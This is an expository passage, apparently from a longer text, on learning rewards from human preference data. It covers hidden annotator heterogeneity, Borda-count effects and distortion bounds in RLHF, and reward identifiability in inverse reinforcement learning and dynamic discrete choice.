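Developers of a reward model often do not know which annotators share the same tastes. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask whether comparisons can reveal these hidden groups. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that an annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, with weights that can differ between annotators.

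One comparison per annotator is not enough to recover the mix of tastes, however many annotators there are. Suppose half of them have a set of weights w and the other half have −w, so the two halves have opposite preferences. If an annotator with weights w picks an answer with probability 0.8, one with weights −w picks it with probability 0.2, and the average is 0.5. The average is 0.5 for every pair of answers and every w, so w cannot be recovered from the data, which would look the same if every annotator were indifferent.

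The example depends on annotators with exactly opposite weights. Paired choices are enough in Lin's proof because everyone prefers more money to less, so no two people have opposite preferences. If developers could assume that every annotator values accuracy, for instance, this counterexample could not arise.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each annotator to pick the best of three answers. Suppose annotators with weights w give the three answers rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If half the annotators have weights w and half have −w, the answers are chosen about 38%, 24% and 38% of the time. Doubling the weights changes these frequencies to 44%, 12% and 44%, and if everyone is indifferent, each answer is chosen 33% of the time. The middle answer's share therefore shows how strong the opposing tastes are, much as choices from the full menu distinguished the office from the school.

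Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometric theorem from 2012 to show that, with unlimited annotators, it is enough for each to choose once among three answers to identify the whole distribution of weights. The features must vary enough, the answers that annotators see must be unrelated to their tastes, and extreme weights must be rare enough. This does not contradict Fishburn's example, because the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of known features limits the possible preferences.

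That assumption can also exclude real tastes. If length is the only feature and three answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, no weight on length makes the 200-word answer anyone's favourite. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, in general, models of this kind can approximate every mix of rankings only if no option's features are a weighted average of the others' or follow from them in a similar way. The example fails this condition because 200 is the average of 100 and 300.

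Chidambaram and colleagues tested their proposal on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Their method sorts annotators into groups and trains a language model for each. When each annotator made one choice, offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposing groups from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, while accuracy for the remaining group fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on large datasets with the true groups labelled reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. The third option therefore helped the opposing groups, as expected from the theory, but left most of the gap between their accuracy and that of the models trained with labelled groups.

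The weights can also be identified if each annotator makes many comparisons, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in realistic reward models. A simpler approach gives all annotators the same reward function and lets only their inverse temperature β differ, which treats disagreement as carelessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, adds that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of request and unreliable on others. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), even the average reward across annotators cannot in general be learned from anonymous comparisons.

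Developers may only want to know whether a split on a single question reflects lasting differences between annotators. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that they cannot tell this from anonymous choices either. As with the canteen's record, a 50/50 split could come from two groups with fixed, opposite preferences or from annotators who each vary their answers. It could also come from annotators who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it.

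Asking the same annotators twice reveals lasting differences between them. If 70% of answers favour one option, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. If annotators contradict their own earlier answers equally often, there are no lasting differences between them. If they never contradict themselves, they split into two groups with fixed preferences. Between these extremes, the gap between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences. Developers can find out how many annotators have no preference only by letting them say so.

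Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on data simulated from their own model, which assumes that an annotator's repeated answers are independent given that annotator's tastes. If annotators remembered and repeated their first answers, or made the same error each time they saw a question, the differences between them would look more lasting than they are.

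## Recovering average utility from many people's comparisons

Developers who train one model for everyone may only need to know which answer has the highest average utility across its users, rather than the whole mix of tastes. The standard method fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons, as if one noisy person had made them all. When tastes differ, the answer that the Bradley–Terry model scores highest can have a lower average utility than another answer.

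### A majority with weak preferences

Suppose each person chooses between answers A and B according to the Bradley–Terry model with an inverse temperature of 10. In this population, 70% of people prefer A by 0.2 and 30% prefer B by 0.9. On average, B is better by 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.13. Someone in the larger group picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%, and someone in the smaller group almost never does, so A wins about 62% of all comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons with the same inverse temperature estimates that A is better by about 0.05. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking.

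The error comes from the curvature of the link function. A preference of 0.2 moves the choice probability 38 percentage points away from one half, while a preference of 0.9 moves it 50 points. The second preference is 4.5 times as strong but has only 1.3 times the effect. If the link function were a straight line, such as 0.5 + 0.5d for a utility difference of d, A would win 43.5% of comparisons and the majority would correctly favour B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that for any link function that is not a straight line, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities.

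The comparisons would give a better answer here if people were less consistent. When β is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, and in this example most comparisons favour B whenever β is below about 4.4. At β = 10, making the minority's preference a hundred times as strong would change A's win rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same effect in a model where utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's own weights in which each person counts according to the variance of their choices. This variance is highest for someone who picks each of two answers half the time and zero for someone who always picks the same one, so the people with the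 strongest preferences have the least influence.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, their mood and the instructions they followed. The paper imagines a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority needs the information badly. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons gives higher scores to answers that leave it out.

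Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. In this setting, an option's Borda count is its average win rate against the other options.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank options in the same order as their observed average win rates. Fitting adjusts each option's score until its predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents. The proof doesn't depend on why people chose as they did, but it requires unlimited data, a separate and freely adjustable score for each option, and pairs whose two options are drawn independently from the same distribution.

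This ranking can differ from the majority's preferences. Suppose 60% of diners rank soup over salad over pasta, 40% rank salad over pasta over soup, and nobody makes mistakes. Soup beats each of the other dishes 60% of the time. Salad beats soup 40% of the time and pasta every time, so its average win rate is 70%. If all pairs are equally common, salad gets the highest fitted reward.

Average utility can favour soup in this example. Suppose the larger group's utilities are 1 for soup, 0.2 for salad and 0 for pasta, and the smaller group's are 0 for soup, 0.5 for salad and 0.2 for pasta. The averages are then 0.6 for soup, 0.32 for salad and 0.08 for pasta. For every pair, the majority prefers the dish with the higher average utility, but the fitted reward gets the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist, so the fitted reward can misorder options even when majorities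 agree with average utility.

The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If the experimenter drew soup and salad equally often and pasta less than a fifth of the time, soup would come first. Adding several versions of pasta to the menu would favor salad, even though nobody's tastes had changed. This is a problem for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

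Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the fitted reward ranks options by average utility. People's deviations from an option's average utility must be independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, and that distribution must be free of certain gaps. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people disagree much more about the value of grant information than about most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons.

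They tested their account on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 52% of prompts designed to elicit one. The rate was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for a model trained on both. Their method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide when annotators used conflicting criteria. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the rate to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary requests. This approach detects disagreement and scores answers cautiously, but it does not recover average utility.

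### When pooled comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons pooled from different people sometimes fit a single Bradley–Terry model exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this happens when the choice frequencies could have arisen by drawing winning answers from one distribution and losing answers, independently, from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers.

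This condition could fail if, for example, someone made each winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two would not be independent. It also fails for the three dishes. Soup's odds are 1.5 to 1 against each of salad and pasta, so the condition would require salad and pasta to be equally strong, but salad always beats pasta.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no Bradley–Terry model fits, training converges to the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over pairs according to how often people compare them. In a simulation, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model. When the data did not fit, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though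 the estimated scores came about as close to their limit as in the first case.

A model can fit the comparisons well even when its scores aren't average utilities. With only two options, a Bradley–Terry model can fit any win rate strictly between 0 and 1, including the 62% for A in the earlier example. Developers who check only how well their reward model predicts comparisons would find nothing wrong with it.

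### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion, a concept from voting theory, to measure how much average utility a method can lose if average utility cannot be recovered exactly. They assume that every person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. For a given population, they divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, and one with a distortion of 2 can lose half the achievable average utility.

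They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 |

For large β, the bound is about β/2. The proof uses a population in which a small minority cares a lot about one special option and everyone else cares slightly about all the others. With β = 10, suppose 4.8% of people value the special option at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special option at 0 and the others at 0.01. Comparisons between any two options then split 50/50. The average utility is 0.048 for the special option and 0.0095 for each of the others, a ratio of 5. Since the comparisons don't reveal which option is special,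 a method can only guess, and it will rarely guess correctly if there are many options.

The bound also follows from the shape of the logistic curve. For β = 10, the choice probability rises at a rate of 2.5 per unit of utility when two options are almost equal, but by only 0.5 in total as the utility difference grows from 0 to 1. A weak preference therefore has up to five times as much effect per unit of utility as a strong one.

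Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Instead of scoring each answer, it looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other mixture. If soup beats salad, salad beats pasta and pasta beats soup, each two thirds of the time, the method picks each dish a third of the time. The mixture also wins at least half its comparisons against the option with the highest average utility. Because a weak preference has, roughly speaking, at most β/2 times the effect of a strong one, that option can't be more than about β/2 times as good as the mixture on average. Nash learning can still lose some average utility. In the example with answers A and B, it picks A, as RLHF does.

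For RLHF, the results depend on how far training can move the model from where it started. If there is no limit, the distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound above (25 for β = 10). Developers usually limit the change, and Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, annotators mostly compare answers with one popular answer that the model hardly ever produces, so the other answers' scores mainly reflect how they do against the popular one. But the model has to choose among those other answers, and the scores can rank them in the wrong order. If the two answers in a pair are not independent draws, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any β.

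Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model produces. They found that in a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be, the distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to β times the mismatch, with the mismatch measured on a logarithmic scale. Without a mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second is best read as a refinement of the first. The finding gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train.

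These worst cases require unusual populations, and the ratio also depends on where the zero of utility is set. In the A and B example, suppose everyone gives a utility of 0 to the answer they like less. The average utility is then 0.14 for A and 0.27 for B, so choosing A loses almost half the achievable utility. If everyone instead gives a utility of 1 to the answer they prefer, the comparisons stay the same, but the averages become 0.73 and 0.86, and choosing A loses 15%.

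The same analysis applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so in principle another model on the list could have about β times the average utility of the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues add that the site deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often, which makes the pairs less like independent draws.

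### Repeated comparisons in one context

The lower bound for all methods assumes that each person makes one comparison. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that average utility can be recovered if people make enough repeated comparisons. In the paper, a context is one person with one task, and within each context the person compares the same two language models several times. Every choice follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, and repeated choices are independent given the context.

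When each person makes many comparisons, the observer can undo the curvature by converting each person's win rate into a utility difference before averaging. With only one comparison per person, the observer learns that A wins 62% of the time, but not that 70% of people pick A about 88% of the time and the rest almost never do. Averaging the utility differences puts B's average utility 0.13 above A's. This method doesn't require people to be similar or any assumption about the mix of tastes.

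With only a few repetitions, each person's estimated utility difference is inaccurate, and with the obvious estimator these errors do not average out across people. That estimator takes the utility difference between −1 and 1 that best fits each person's choices. For someone whose true difference is 1, estimates can be too low but never too high, so their average is too low. With d repetitions, this bias is of order 1/√d, and adding people does not reduce it. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, the bias has to be smaller than Δ, so the number of repetitions must grow in proportion to 1/Δ².

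Removing the constraint creates a different problem. If A wins W of d comparisons, the unconstrained estimate is log(W/(d − W))/β, which is infinite when one model wins every time. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithms with harmonic numbers, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. The estimate becomes

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β.

This is always finite, and its expected value has a simple form. If p is the probability that this person picks A, the true utility difference is 1/β times the infinite sum

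(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …,

and the expected value of the estimate is 1/β times the first d terms. The bias is therefore the rest of the sum, which shrinks exponentially as d grows. The table shows by how much each estimator falls short, on average, for a person with β = 2 and a true utility difference of 1.

| Comparisons per person | Constrained estimate | Harmonic estimate |
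|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Because the bias shrinks exponentially, the number of repetitions needed grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The probability of any particular sequence of d choices is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations produce identical data if the averages of p, p², …, p^d are the same in both. But the utility difference is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which is not a polynomial, so its average can be positive in one population and negative in the other. The largest gap that can be hidden this way shrinks exponentially with d, so detecting a gap of Δ takes at least on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions.

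Most contexts don't need the full number of comparisons. The k-th term of the sum depends on the probability that the same model wins k times in a row, which the observer can estimate from the first k choices. Aiyer and Shao therefore stop at random in each context, usually early, and give more weight to the later terms when they reach them. In an experiment with simulated users, this method averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context. In simulated populations they built from 140,000 real votes on language models, the constrained estimator needed many more repetitions when the mix of tasks was unfavourable, while the other methods were hardly affected.

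The constant factor can be large when people are very consistent. In the example with β = 10, the harmonic estimate has the right sign on average only with 60 or more comparisons per person. The minority almost always picks B, so distinguishing a preference of 0.9 from a much weaker one takes many repetitions. With two comparisons per person, the harmonic estimate is no better than counting votes.

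The assumption of independence may also be hard to satisfy, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make weak preferences look strong. Existing data also contain few repeated comparisons. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release of Chatbot Arena's data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and a user's votes did not necessarily compare the same two models on the same task.

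### Changing the loss function

Developers who have only one comparison per person can still use the sign estimator, proposed by Aouad and colleagues. It fits the reward model by minimizing the number of comparisons the model gets wrong, instead of the usual logistic loss. The sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities if people's tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average. This assumption plays the same role as symmetric noise does for a single demonstrator.

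In tests on language-model simulations of real people, without assuming symmetry, the method's results differed from the population's true average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard method. The method would not help with answers A and B, where tastes are lopsided and the majority favours the worse answer.

Other changes to the loss have different goals. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to stop paraphrases from affecting the scores by giving each answer less weight the more similar answers there are. The result depends on how similarity is measured. They also explain that a reward model that scores many answers with the same few parameters can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found a reweighting of the Bradley–Terry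 loss that prevents this and makes the ranking respect majority preferences. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs loss functions that correspond to various classical voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

A ranking that follows majority preferences is fairer in one sense, but it is further from the ranking by average utility whenever a minority has much more at stake. None of these methods can identify such a minority from one anonymous comparison per person.

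### Guarantees for groups

Many AI systems have information about their users, such as their settings or earlier instructions, and can give different answers to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to extend Nash learning to groups. Training separately for each group would work if the groups did not overlap, but a user who is both a nurse and a beginner should receive one answer that suits both groups. With 20 overlapping groups, there could be about a million combinations, most with too little data to train on separately.

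Brodkey and colleagues learn a single policy whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. Within every group, no fixed mixture of answers should noticeably beat this policy. This gives each group the same distortion bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Guaranteeing the bound for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as guaranteeing it for the whole population.

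The guarantee improves when members of a group have similar tastes. If almost all of them share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the A and B example, a system that knew which users belonged to the minority could give them B and everyone else A, which is better than giving everyone the same answer. If the known groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the worst-case bound does not improve.

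Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other people's ratings to measure the results. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

### Whether different people's utilities can be compared

Average utility makes sense only if one person's utility difference of 0.9 is larger than another's of 0.2. As with Ann's and Ben's preferences for soup, we can't establish this from choices unless we know how noisy each person is. The A and B example assumes that everyone has the same β. If the minority instead preferred B by only 0.2 but had a β of 45, they would choose B with the same probability, since 45 × 0.2 = 10 × 0.9, and observing more of their choices wouldn't help us tell the two cases apart. But A would now have the higher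 average utility, by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Another convention gives each person's favourite option a utility of 1 and their least favourite a utility of 0. With only two options, every preference then has a strength of 1, so the option with more supporters wins. Adding an option that some people hate would shrink the differences between their utilities for the other options, and could change which of those options has the highest average. Ratings such as those of the coffees don't avoid the problem, because one drinker's four may mean the same as another's three.

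Aouad and colleagues justify average utility with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed, roughly, that if individuals and society both maximise expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Choosing equal weights requires a common unit of utility, which people's choices can't provide.

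Even with a common unit, people may disagree about whether to maximise the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with an answer that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, also ranks the first answer higher. It doesn't need a common unit, since doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, it needs a meaningful zero for each person, which comparisons don't provide either.

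The argument for counting intensity is strongest in cases like the Pell Grant, where most people would agree, on reflection, that the minority has more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, for example if a small group felt strongly about something harmful. They point out that annotators can already gain influence under Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If a method gave strong preferences more weight, annotators would also have a reason to exaggerate, which they could do in the repeated-comparison scheme by giving the same answer every time.

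## Inferring rewards from a noisy demonstrator's actions over time

When actions affect later choices, an observer inferring the reward has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to. For example, a driver who brakes at a junction may value what braking leads to rather than being slow.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

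Suppose a bus has an engine that is either good or worn, and each month its manager keeps or replaces the engine. The next month, the engine is worn if the manager kept it and good if the manager replaced it. The bus earns 3 in a month when it runs on a good engine and 0 in any other month, when it is either broken down or in the workshop. Let γ be 0.5.

The action value Q(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of continuing as well as possible:

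Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′),

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the highest action value available there. In the example, V is 4 for a good engine and 2 for a worn one. Keeping a good engine is worth 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and replacing it is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. With a worn engine, keeping is worth 1 and replacing is worth 2.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the demonstrator's actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the method's largest published application. Researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

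### Three behavioural models

An observer needs a behavioural model, a rule for how rewards produce actions. The simplest is optimality, under which the manager always takes the action with the highest value.

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / (sum of e^(βQ(s, b)) over all actions b).

This is Luce's formula with action values in place of utilities. With β = 1, the manager keeps a good engine 88% of the time and replaces a worn one 73% of the time.

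These action values assume the manager will act optimally from next month on, although the same model implies they won't. The maximum causal entropy model removes this inconsistency. Its demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the actions. Action probabilities still follow the formula above, but V(s) is now (1/β) × log of the sum of e^(βQ(s, a)) over the actions, instead of the highest Q(s, a). In the example the change is small, and the manager now replaces a worn engine 72% of the time.

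Under either noisy model, the likelihood of a reward function r is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed actions:

L(r) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_T | s_T).

When a Boltzmann-rational manager keeps a good engine and then replaces it once it is worn, the likelihood of these actions is 0.88 × 0.73 ≈ 0.64, compared with 0.25 if every reward were zero. An observer can pick the rewards with the highest likelihood, or combine the likelihood with prior beliefs about rewards.

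Maximum causal entropy methods usually search for the reward that minimises how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, counting the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with unlimited data this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error counts only differences in the weights that affect behaviour, and more demonstrations do not reduce uncertainty about the other differences.

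### Log-probabilities and action values

Under both noisy models, the logarithm of the odds between two actions gives the difference in their values:

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

When the engine is worn, the odds of replacing it are 0.73 to 0.27, and the logarithm of this ratio is 1. Both actions earn 0 that month, so the manager's preference for replacement comes entirely from having a good engine afterwards. An observer who read this logarithm as a difference in immediate reward would wrongly conclude that the manager likes replacing worn engines.

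The example has four unknown rewards, but the policy provides only two independent probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same count for n states and k actions. There are nk rewards and n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined. They prove for the maximum causal entropy model that, for any choice of a value V(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

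Every policy that takes every action with positive probability therefore has some reward that fits it perfectly. So a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the behavioural model is correct, unless the observer restricted the possible rewards in advance.

### Potential shaping

The rewards that fit the same policy are related by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. The table shows the effect when Φ is 2 for a good engine and 0 for a worn one.

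| Engine and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Good, replace | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Worn, keep | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worn, replace | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The rewards look different, but the gap between the two actions is still 2 for a good engine and 1 for a worn one, so the manager behaves the same way.

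To prove this for any potential, let g and w be the potentials of a good and a worn engine. Suppose shaping lowers every action value by the potential of the current state, so that V becomes 4 − g for a good engine and 2 − w for a worn one. The four action values are then

- good, keep: (3 + 0.5w − g) + 0.5(2 − w) = 4 − g
- good, replace: (0 + 0.5g − g) + 0.5(4 − g) = 2 − g
- worn, keep: (0 + 0.5w − w) + 0.5(2 − w) = 1 − w
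- worn, replace: (0 + 0.5g − w) + 0.5(4 − g) = 2 − w

These match what we supposed, and the equations for action values have only one solution. Both actions in a state lose the same amount, so the factor e^(−βg) or e^(−βw) cancels from the Boltzmann formula and the probabilities stay the same.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general proof that rewards differing only by potential shaping produce the same policy under the maximum causal entropy model. The converse also holds, so unlimited data from a given environment identify the reward up to shaping if the behavioural model is right and β is known. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

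Shaping doesn't affect how policies compare in the observed environment. Over a sequence of states, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Starting with a good engine, the best policy is worth 4 under the original reward and 2 under the shaped one, while never replacing the engine is worth 3 and 1. The observer thus recovers the differences between policies' values, and therefore their ordering. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that under maximum causal entropy, an observer who only wants these differences can use log π(a | s) as the reward.

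The recovered reward may fail when the environment changes. Suppose a new supplier delivers engines that are already worn. Replacing a worn engine is now pointless, so under the original reward the manager does it half the time, by chance. Under the shaped reward, each replacement still earns 1, so the model predicts that the manager will replace worn engines 73% of the time. An AI system trained on the shaped reward would keep making these pointless replacements, even though that reward perfectly explained the manager's earlier behaviour.

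Some predictions about new conditions do not depend on whether we use the original or the shaped rewards. A known tax on replacements, measured in units of reward, changes both rewards by the same amount and does not affect the transitions, so the predicted response is the same. This is also true if someone forbids an action.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists reached the same limit independently. In 1987, John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, a maintenance manager, replaced bus engines. The study extended McFadden's random utility models to decisions over time, an approach economists call dynamic discrete choice. In these models, only the decision maker sees the random part of each action's reward.

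If the random parts are independent Gumbel draws, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the maximum causal entropy model. Kang proves that the two models generate the same distribution of states and actions. In the economists' model, choices vary because what the actions are worth changes from moment to moment, whereas in the entropy model they vary because the demonstrator prefers varied behaviour. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would have such a preference. Choice data can't show which explanation is right, just as the canteen's record could not distinguish slips from changing tastes.

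Economists inferred rewards mainly to predict behaviour under conditions nobody had observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, whose high tax on new cars had varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. Researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences and simulated how they would respond to lower taxes.

In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that choice probabilities determine rewards only up to a potential, and showed that the analyst can resolve this ambiguity with an anchor action, whose reward is already known in every state. Suppose a month in the workshop earns 0 whatever the state of the engine. Then the value x of replacing any engine is half the value of having a good one, so x = 0.5V(good). The choice probabilities show that keeping a good engine is worth 2 more than replacing it, so V(good) = x + 2. Solving these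 equations gives x = 2 and V(good) = 4, and the remaining rewards follow. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this method so that the analyst can fix an average reward in each state instead of the reward of one action.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are defensible because they concern different uses of the reward. Any anchor fits the observed behaviour and ranks policies correctly in the same environment, but in a new environment the anchor is a factual claim that may be false. Suppose the manager's true rewards were the shaped ones in the table. An analyst who set the reward for replacement to 0 would recover 3, 0, 0 and 0, which would fit the behaviour perfectly. But if the new supplier's engines were useless, the analyst would expect the manager to replace worn engines half the time,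 when the true rate would be 73%.

Another solution is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the engine example, this leaves only a constant undetermined, because any non-constant potential would give the two actions different rewards. The assumption is wrong here, though, because a good engine earns 3 only if the manager keeps it running.

### Several environments and discount rates

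An observer can avoid such assumptions by watching the manager act on the same reward under different conditions. Suppose the manager is about to retire and stops caring about later months, so γ falls to 0 and action values equal immediate rewards. Under the original reward, the manager keeps a good engine 95% of the time and replaces a worn one 50% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the figures would be 88% and 73%. Together with the earlier record at γ = 0.5, the new choices determine all four rewards up to a common constant, which never affects behaviour.

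Cao and colleagues proved that two discount rates or two sets of transition probabilities are in general enough for identification, if they differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potentials. Identification fails if a potential in the first environment and another in the second can change the reward in exactly the same way. The result also makes the behavioural model testable, because there may be no single reward that fits both records.

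Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check the condition by computing the rank of a matrix built from the discount rates and transition probabilities. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In a simulated grid with 100 cells, changing either the discount rate or the randomness of movement was enough to reach that rank. However, this test assumes unlimited data. Cao and colleagues point out that if the two environments are nearly equivalent, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

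Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the demonstrator does, such as the weather. The manager's actions cannot show whether they enjoy sunny days, because nothing they do affects the weather.

This ambiguity is often harmless, since an agent that can't affect the weather doesn't need to know how good or bad the weather is. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid in which random wind pushed the agent around. Even many demonstrators with different winds were not enough to identify the reward, but any reward that fitted four of them also produced the best policy under new wind patterns. In a model of company investment, two demonstrators were enough to predict behaviour in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward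 itself only by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities.

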